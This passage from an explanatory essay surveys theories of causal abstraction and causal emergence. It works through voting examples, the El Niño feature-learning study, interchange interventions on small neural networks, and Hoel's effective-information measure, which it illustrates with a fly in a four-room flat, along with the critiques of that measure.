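Their next example has two models with the same two variables. In one, *X*₁ determines *X*₂, and in the other the variables are unconnected. If ω translates "set *X*₁ to 1" into "set both variables to 1", each model counts as a transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether *X*₁ causes *X*₂. The translation of the intervention has supplied the missing causal link. Beckers and Halpern therefore add requirements step by step:

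| Relation | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree for the permitted interventions, given one probability distribution over background situations |
| Uniform transformation | They agree for every such distribution |
| Abstraction | τ determines ω, and every coarse state has at least one fine state that realises it |
| Strong abstraction | Every intervention on the coarse variables has a fine counterpart |
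| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own group of fine variables, and no two groups overlap |

Some useful coarse models meet the earlier requirements but not the later ones. Physicists calculate a falling object's kinetic and potential energy from its mass, height and velocity. Mass affects both energies, so the fine variables do not divide into one group for each energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies without fixing either, and the coarse model cannot represent that intervention. If the permitted interventions set mass, height and velocity together, the energies are still an abstraction of the fine model, though not a strong one. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and the election with the newspaper fits it.

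### Sorting fine states by their effects

In these examples somebody has already chosen the coarse variables. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, show how to derive them. They put two fine states of the cause in the same class if and only if setting one gives each possible effect the same probability as setting the other. The result, which they call the fundamental causal partition, is the coarsest grouping that loses no causal information.

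Monday's three votes have eight possible states. When Dan and Eve read the newspaper, only two classes of states matter for Tuesday's votes and the result: fewer than two votes for the motion, or at least two. When they copy Ann, the two classes are "Ann votes for" and "Ann votes against". The partition finds the right coarse variable in each case, and it shows that the exact total is more detailed than necessary even when Dan and Eve read the newspaper.

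Chalupka and colleagues tested a program on simulated recordings from 100 neurons. Images with a horizontal bar usually made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse, and images with a vertical bar usually made them fire in a rhythm. The other half sometimes fired in a rhythm of their own, whatever the image. From 10,000 images, the program identified the two bars as the relevant image features and ignored the unrelated rhythm, although it was conspicuous in the recordings.

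Grouping states by their effects in this way requires experiments, which are impossible on something the size of the Pacific. But Chalupka and colleagues also proved that classes based on observed probabilities almost always need at most merging to become the causal classes. The observed classes may separate states that have the same effects, but they generally don't combine states that have different effects.

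Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, applied the method to the climate. El Niño is a warming of the eastern Pacific that occurs every few years, and La Niña is the opposite, a cooling. The researchers had 13,140 pairs of maps for the years 1979 to 2014, one showing the east–west wind near the equator and the other the temperature of the sea surface. Their program worked in three steps:

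1. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. The program grouped together wind maps that led to similar predictions.
3. It grouped temperature maps by how likely they were with each group of winds.

The program received no information about when El Niños had happened, but one of its four temperature groups showed the tongue of warm water typical of El Niño. About 75 percent of the weeks in that group were at least half a degree warmer than normal in the region that American forecasters use to define El Niño. Another group matched La Niña about as well. The El Niño pattern occurred only when the wind at the equator was unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time. A standard program that grouped the temperature maps by appearance alone did worse, even with up to 16 groups.

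This is good evidence that El Niño is more than a convention of weather services, but it does not show that the winds cause El Niño. The data are observational, and the theorem about merging covers only systems without feedback, whereas sea temperatures also change the wind. The researchers suggest testing the causal claim in climate simulations, where they could switch the wind from one class to another. The study also treats El Niño as a value of the effect, so it provides little evidence about El Niño as a coarse cause of droughts or floods.

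### Coarse models that do not quite fit

Chalupka and colleagues point out that exact matches between fine states are extremely unlikely in principle, so a science that uses coarse variables must assume approximate ones. Beckers and Halpern made a similar point about their own definition, and later developed a theory of approximate abstraction with Eberhardt.

How good an approximation is depends on how we combine its errors. Applied to the voters who copy Ann, the newspaper model predicts the wrong result for two of the eight ways of fixing Monday's votes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If all eight are equally likely, the model is wrong a quarter of the time. Judged by its worst case, it fails completely, and a campaign focused on winning over Ann would often produce that case.

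In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring a coarse explanation on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Scores based only on comparing outputs, or on finding information inside the system, did not reliably distinguish the accepted explanations from the broken ones. Scores based on interventions did, but only if the interventions also changed the fine variables the explanation left out.

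The voters who copy Ann show why the last condition matters. A model that omits Ann and always sets Tuesday's total at 2 passes every test in which only Ben's and Cat's votes change, but it fails when Ann's vote changes. Méloux and colleagues built both requirements into a new score, which passed all their tests. However, they made the maps between fine and coarse variables by hand, so their results are about checking a proposed explanation, which is easier than finding one.

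Another response is to redefine coarse interventions. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) imagine two cheap insurance plans. Insurers approve 90 percent of claims under one and 10 percent under the other, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect. They treat it as a random choice between the two plans, much as Zhu and colleagues did for the two shop owners.

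As a side effect, a coarse model that records only "cheap" or "expensive" makes the company appear to affect approval even when the type of plan is fixed. In the example, 80 percent of customers with cheap plans at one company have the good plan, compared with 20 percent at the other, so approval rates among these customers are 74 and 26 percent. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan.

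Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that some coarse models cannot have full structural equations. Suppose a variable *U* can be 1, 2 or 3, these are the most detailed states there are, and *Y* always equals *U*. A coarse variable that records only whether *U* is 1 does not determine *Y*, because *Y* may be 2 or 3 when *U* is not 1. The usual remedy is to add a hidden variable that determines which value *Y* takes. But structural causal models allow every combination of their variables' values, so the hidden variable would also have to take different values when *U* is 1. It would then divide a state that has no finer divisions, and therefore does not stand for anything real.

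Most definitions of abstraction require structural equations at both levels, so they would exclude this coarse model even though the fine one is deterministic. Beckers sketches a wider definition that assigns probabilities to the fine states behind each coarse value, but leaves it for later work. He also doubts that a map τ always exists. People use words such as "inflation" and "civil war" in causal claims without deciding which detailed states of the world those words cover. Someone has to decide that before the check described here can begin.

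According to Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a formalism based on category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and show that many existing definitions are special cases of it. They also introduce a stricter notion, which requires the coarse model to match the fine one mechanism by mechanism as well as in its overall responses to interventions.

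### Swapping states inside a network

Researchers who study voters or oceans can carry out few of the interventions that these definitions mention, but a researcher who studies an artificial neural network can read and set every number inside it. The network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before.

Psychologists have long used a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: both pairs match, or neither does. In symbols, the answer is (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*). The obvious algorithm has two steps:

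1. Work out *P*, whether *a* equals *b*, and *Q*, whether *c* equals *d*.
2. Answer "yes" if *P* and *Q* are the same, and otherwise "no".

Even if a network always answers correctly, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it does this or reaches them in some other way.

A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how to find out. Each input is 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

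max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), max(0, *c* − *d*), max(0, *d* − *c*)

The first two units are both zero if *a* equals *b*, and otherwise one of them is 1. Together they seem to store *P*, and the other two seem to store *Q*. Let *p* be the sum of the first pair and *q* the sum of the second. Later layers compute

max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

which is 0 if *p* and *q* are equal and 0.01 if they differ. An output of 0 means "yes".

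To test whether the first two units really store *P*, a researcher swaps their state between two inputs:

1. Run the network on (1, 1, 1, 0). The first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the answer is "no", because only the first pair matches.
2. Run it on an input whose first pair differs, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), and record the first two units, (0, 1).
3. Run the first input again, but replace its first two units with the recorded values. The layer is now (0, 1, 1, 0), and the output is 0, which means "yes".

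The algorithm gives the same result, because changing *P* from true to false while *Q* stays false makes the two equal and the answer becomes "yes". Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. "The first pair differs" has two realisers in this network, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both have the same effect on the answer.

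Networks that learn a task from examples are seldom organized so neatly. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on this task and could not find separate groups of units for *P* and *Q*. But the two-step algorithm fitted the network after they rotated a layer's activity space, making each new variable a weighted mixture of the units.

This led Geiger and colleagues to define what it means to implement a computation. A system implements an algorithm if one can redescribe the system without losing information and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which kinds of redescription one permits.

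### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every kind of map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The result depends on a few further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

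Roughly, if a layer still identifies the input, a complicated enough map can label each of its states with the values the algorithm would have for that input. It can also make each swap produce a state that leads to the required answer. Building such a map requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples instead of a general pattern.

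Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs, rotations and similar linear maps fitted the two-step algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network but much worse in the third. More flexible maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, and reached more than 80 percent accuracy in a network with random connections that had never learned the task.

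The researchers then used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. Only the larger models learned to do this, but flexible maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, so for them the evidence is experimental. Perfect matches were sometimes hard to find. For another algorithm on the task with two pairs, even the flexible maps reached only about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

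Philosophers have faced a version of this problem before. Putnam argued in 1988 that simple accounts of computation make computation trivial. If a system runs a program whenever its successive states can be paired with the program's successive states, then a rock warming in the sun runs every program, because we can label its temperature at nine o'clock as the first state, its temperature at ten as the second, and so on. David Chalmers replied that a program's states have parts, and that the causal relations among those parts must match too. Interchange interventions test these relations, but Sutter and colleagues' result makes this match trivial as well.

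The election shows how a coarse model can pass its tests because of the map rather than the system. Suppose that Dan and Eve copy Ann, and an analyst defines "Monday's support" as twice Ann's vote plus Ben's, which runs from 0 to 3, like the total. The rule "Dan and Eve vote for the motion if Monday's support is at least 2" then passes every test. But support is at least 2 exactly when Ann votes for the motion, so the analyst's definition of support hides the fact that Dan and Eve copy Ann.

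Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with the same problem. It computes (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*) from all four inputs in a single step. It also computes whether *a* equals *b*, but never uses the result. After a suitable redescription, this circuit implements the two-step algorithm. But to "set *P* to false", an experimenter must also replace the rule that produces the answer with one that checks whether *c* and *d* differ, and so must supply the algorithm's second step.

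### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as rotations. These are simple, and a later layer can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large language model trained in the ordinary way. But other researchers found that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored the symbols in nested layers, like an onion. No linear map can separate these layers, so a rule that allowed only linear maps would miss variables of this kind.

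Sutter and colleagues found some support for the restriction. As the largest language model learned its task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible maps were almost perfect from the beginning. But the researchers could not show from this that linear maps are the right ones. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the network itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. Allowing non-linear maps means trading a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the researchers know of no principled way to do so. Earlier researchers who trained small programs to read information out of networks faced the same trade-off and never settled it.

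One could instead admit only maps that pick out natural properties, or only those that respect what a network's internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that neither restriction follows from interventionism. Even an absurdly complicated map lets an experimenter control the network and correctly predict what would happen under each permitted change, and interventionists require little more. Franklin-Hall found the same gap in interventionism when she combined red targets, food and tickles into one cause of a pigeon's pecking.

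Geiger and colleagues therefore accept that networks implement nearly every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted, but they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. An algorithm explains a system's behaviour if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces and also knows up from down. If the child uses the two-step algorithm, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If they can't, they have learned something narrower.

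This is a better standard than a list of permitted maps, because researchers can test it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But in their main experiments, the maps carried over to new examples of the same kind, including in untrained networks. A fair test therefore needs cases that differ from the training examples in ways that should not matter to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments that did this with linear maps. In those experiments, the variables researchers had located helped predict how a model would handle a price in an unfamiliar currency.

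## A four-state system: can a coarse cause be the stronger one?

A coarse model that passes the tests for causal abstraction gives the same answers as the fine model, with less detail. Some researchers go further and claim that causes can be stronger in the coarse model. List and Menzies argued that a coarse cause can exclude its realiser, but they did not measure the strength of either. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a measure and found systems in which the coarse description scores higher than the fine one, which they called causal emergence.

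A fly in a four-room flat is a system with four states, small enough to check by hand. Open doors connect rooms 1, 2 and 3, and the door of room 4 is shut. Once a minute, a fly in the connected rooms picks one of the three at random, possibly the one it is already in. A fly in room 4 stays there. The fine-grained variable records which room the fly is in. The coarse-grained variable records only whether the fly is in the connected rooms or in room 4, which never changes.

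### Effective information

The measure, effective information, comes from an imaginary experiment:

1. Put the fly in a room chosen at random, with the same probability for each room.
2. Record which room it is in a minute later.
3. Calculate how much the later room reveals about the starting room, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

This kind of information is symmetric, so we can also calculate how much the starting room reveals about the later one. Without knowing the starting room, the fly is equally likely to end up in any of the four rooms, an uncertainty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it started in room 4, no uncertainty remains, so the starting room reveals 2 bits. If it started in a connected room, three possibilities remain, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the starting room reveals only 0.415 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415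 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

We can repeat the experiment with the two parts of the flat, using a coin toss to decide whether the fly goes into the connected part or room 4. A minute later the fly is still in the same part, so its location reveals the toss completely. The effective information is 1 bit, which is more than 0.81.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the difference by splitting effective information into two factors:

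effective information = log₂(number of states) × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if each state has a single possible successor and 0 if every state is equally likely to come next. Degeneracy is 0 if all states are equally common as successors and 1 if every state leads to the same one.

| | Four rooms | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(number of states) | 2 | 1 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 |
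| Degeneracy | 0 | 0 |
| Effective information | 0.81 | 1 |

Merging the connected rooms halves the first factor but more than doubles the second. On Hoel's reading, merging removes noise. A fly in one of the connected rooms will stay among them, but nobody can predict which one it will visit next. He compares this with the codes engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. Suppose someone sends messages by placing the fly. Using the rooms as four signals would produce frequent errors, because the receiver cannot tell rooms 1, 2 and 3 apart. Using the two parts as two signals, equally often, gets every message through and carries 1 bit a minute, the most this system can carry.

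The gap grows with the number of connected rooms. With 999 connected rooms and one shut room, effective information is about 0.01 bits for the rooms and still 1 bit for the parts. The gap can also arise without chance. If a lamp always drew the fly from any connected room to room 1, every step would be certain, but we could not tell from the fly's later room which connected room it had come from. Effective information would again be 0.81 bits for the rooms and 1 bit for the parts. Hoel's deterministic example is a network of six logic gates, where coarse-graining raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

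### Two different experiments

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objected that Hoel compares two different experiments. Choosing among four rooms puts the fly in the connected part three times out of four, while tossing a coin puts it there half the time. The second experiment could produce the higher figure because it is more informative, whichever variable one records.

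Aaronson used a system with eight states, but his point is easy to see in the flat. Effective information in the strict sense requires equal probabilities, so the table gives the more general quantity, the information that the starting position carries about the later one:

| How the experimenter places the fly | Recording rooms | Recording parts |
|---|---|---|
| Each room has probability 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
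| Each part has probability 1/2, and each connected room 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Within either experiment, the coarse variable is no more informative than the fine one. Aaronson argues more generally that because the room determines the part, the fine description is at least as informative as the coarse one when both are assessed under the same experiment. Here the two tie because, once we know the part, the exact starting room doesn't help predict which part or room comes next.

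Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, arguing that if experimenters had to weight coarse states by the number of fine states behind them, they would have to count the atoms in a light switch to measure how strongly it affects the bulb. He also objected to the opposite adjustment, which derives the fine experiment's probabilities from the coarse one's, because it treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale.

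The light switch is a good reason to think 1 bit is a sensible figure for the coarse variable. An electrician testing a switch tries "up" and "down", and does not try "up" more often just because more arrangements of atoms realise it. But this does not show that the fine variable is a weaker cause. An experimenter can toss a coin to choose an exact room for the fly and record the exact room it is in a minute later, and the record will contain 1 bit. The fine variable gets a lower figure only if one insists on a different experiment for it.

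### Merging unlike states

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to the equal probabilities, but for what they do to the choice of coarse variable. Eberhardt had worked with Chalupka on sorting fine states by their effects, and he and Lee show that maximising effective information can group states with different effects. In one of their systems, the probabilities of moving to each state are as follows:

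| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information is 0.6787 bits for the three states and 0.6788 bits when states 1 and 2 are combined, so Hoel's rule merges them. But the system's probability of moving to state 3 is 20 percent from state 1 and 10 percent from state 2. Hoel's definition assigns the merged state the average, 15 percent. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to treating every intervention on total cholesterol as half HDL and half LDL. They see no reason why setting a coarse variable should amount to an equal mixture of all the states that realise it.

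The rule can also go wrong in the other direction. If the first row becomes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, both states lead to state 3 with a probability of 10 percent. Setting the merged state is then a well-defined macro intervention for whether the system reaches state 3. Yet the rule keeps the two states apart, because effective information is 0.761 bits for the three states and 0.758 bits for the merged version.

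Second, Eberhardt and Lee think it should not matter whether one merges states before or after working out what happens over two steps. But they give a three-state system in which Hoel's rule merges two states if one looks at single steps and none if one looks at pairs of steps. Whether causation "emerges" then depends on how often one measures the system.

They add that Hoel's measure describes what a system *could* transmit if something set its coarse states equally often. Whether anything in nature does so is an empirical question. If flies nearly always enter the flat through a window in room 1, the shut room contributes almost nothing to what actually happens.

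### More causation or a better description

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, a draft that led to a 2021 article, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts that the coarse description is more informative in Hoel's sense but denies that this reveals any new causal power. Hoel's measure relies on interventions, and Dewhurst thinks interventionism is better suited to identifying what explains an outcome than to identifying what powers things have. Like Woodward, he holds that every coarse intervention is also a fine one, so only the description of the change differs.

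Dewhurst still thinks Hoel has found something objective. He connects it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. On this reading, effective information helps show which systems are worth describing coarsely.

The critics disagree about how much of Hoel's result to accept. Aaronson thinks the advantage disappears in a fair comparison. Eberhardt and Lee think a theory of coarse causes is possible, but that it should use only the effects of interventions, without assuming a distribution over them. Dewhurst would keep the measure as a guide to explanation.

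### A dozen measures of causal strength

One reply is that the result does not depend on effective information. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They argue that nearly all of the measures combine two quantities, which they call causal primitives:

- *Sufficiency* is the probability of the effect given the cause.
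- *Necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect given some other cause.

Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on a simulated system of sixteen states in two groups of eight, which jumps from one group to the other at every step. They varied how predictable the exact state was and how interventions were chosen: all states equally often, states as often as they occur naturally, or only states similar to the actual one. With one exception, every measure was higher for the groups than for the exact states in some conditions, especially when the exact states were hard to predict. The exception was overall effective information with natural frequencies, which is close to the comparison Aaronson wanted. Comolatti and Hoel respond that with natural frequencies this quantity is only a statistical association, which most people do not regard as a measure of causation.

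The flat shows why other measures avoid Aaronson's objection. The philosopher Ellery Eells measured a cause's strength as the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it. A fly that starts in room 1 has a 1/3 chance of being in room 1 a minute later. If it starts in one of the other three rooms, chosen at random, that chance is 2/9, so the difference is 1/9. For room 4 the difference is 1. The average over all starting rooms is 1/3, whereas for the two parts the difference is always 1, however often the experimenter starts the fly in each part.

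This difference is real. Room 1 scores low because the alternatives include rooms 2 and 3, which have the same effects, and because the effect is specified as an exact room, not because the fine variable has less influence. If the alternative is room 4 and the effect is "in the connected part", room 1 also scores 1. In effect, the measures give higher scores for proportionality, the standard by which red explains the pigeon's pecking better than scarlet does.

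The agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than a dozen separate confirmations, since they share the same two ingredients and some are identical. The simulation was designed so that the grouped version was perfectly predictable, whatever the exact states did. In *Consilience in Causation*, a version published three years later, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) stress that the effect is not universal, and that in many systems without uncertainty the fine description has the stronger causes.

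### Credit for several scales

Hoel (2025) replaced the original theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He accepted that it should not depend on equal probabilities. He also accepted, as Eberhardt and Lee had pointed out, that it wrongly picked out one best scale and disregarded the others, although scientists study brains as neurons, as columns of neurons and as whole regions.

The revised score is determinism minus degeneracy, without the factor for the number of states. Hoel calculates it along a path from the finest description to the coarsest useful one and credits each step with whatever it adds. He uses only consistent groupings, which reproduce the fine system's behaviour exactly from every starting state. This rule excludes Eberhardt and Lee's merger of states that lead to state 3 with different probabilities. For the flat, one path is:

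| Description | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rooms 1 and 2 merged | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Rooms 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain from merging, 0.59, is the degree of causal emergence. The fine description still makes its own causal contribution, so neither level excludes the other. In the published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) also measures a system's complexity by how the gains are spread over the steps.

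Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each scale, but the gain no longer depends on them. If the experimenter puts the fly in the connected part three times out of four, as Aaronson wanted, the score for the two parts falls to 0.81, still above the 0.41 for the four rooms. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits in that experiment. Their scores differ because the maximum is 2 bits for four rooms and 1 bit for two parts.

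In a flat with two separate pairs of connected rooms, effective information is 1 bit for both the four rooms and the two pairs, so the original theory finds no emergence. The revised score rises from 0.5 to 1 when the rooms are grouped into pairs, and Hoel regards this as a case that the original theory missed. But the coarse cause is "stronger" only in the sense that it is more reliable for its size, and it gives no more information about where the fly will be.

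Different paths through the groupings can give different credits, and Hoel has not yet settled how to combine them. The number of groupings also grows from 15 for four states to about 50 trillion for twenty, so researchers have to rely on shortcuts for larger systems.

### A world without noise

Suppose the fly always goes from room 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Each room has one successor, so there is no noise and determinism is 1. No two rooms have the same successor, so there are no common causes (Hoel's term for several states that lead to the same effect) and degeneracy is 0. The fine description already has the highest possible score, so merging rooms cannot raise it and causal emergence is zero.

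Under Newton's laws, the exact state of a closed system determines its later states, and two different exact states never become the same one. If the fundamental laws work this way, there is no emergence in Hoel's sense relative to a complete fine-grained description of the world.

Hoel accepts the conditional but doubts that it matters much. Physicists do not know whether their final theory will be deterministic, and chaotic systems can amplify a tiny amount of real chance. He also argues that only a model of the whole universe could be free of uncertainty, and that such a model would contain no causation because nothing outside it could intervene.

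The last argument is doubtful, since we can ask what would have happened if the fly had started elsewhere without supposing that anyone reached in from outside the universe. Hoel has a stronger case for ordinary scientific models, which cover only part of the world. A pendulum comes to rest from any starting height, so many starting states share one outcome. The differences between them remain in the motion of the surrounding air, which the model leaves out.

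But this makes the amount of emergence depend on what the model leaves out. The fly seems to choose rooms at random because the model omits its brain and the draughts in the flat. If those factors determine where it goes, a model that included them would contain less noise, and the merger would gain less. Comolatti and Hoel accept that the "microscale" is only the lowest scale under study and need not be fundamental. Their results therefore do not answer the exclusion argument, which compares a decision with a physical cause complete enough to guarantee the effect, leaving no noise for the decision to remove.

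### Rival measures

Hoel has since begun designing systems whose hierarchies of scales have different shapes, some top-heavy and some bottom-heavy like pyramids. His essay *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* announces a paper about them. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares Hoel's theory with one by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, which defines emergence differently and doesn't require anyone to choose a grouping first. Rosas and colleagues look for synergy, the information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. For example, you can't tell from one switch alone whether two switches are in the same position. Hoel objects that this approach measures statistical association instead of causation. Yuan and colleagues also describe neural networks that search data, including brain recordings, for the coarse variables with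 the most effective information.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that measures can rank the same system differently. They define emergence as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen grouping, and conclude that it depends on the observer who makes these choices. The flat with two pairs of rooms supports this conclusion, since it shows no emergence if the property is effective information but a good deal if the property is Hoel's revised score.
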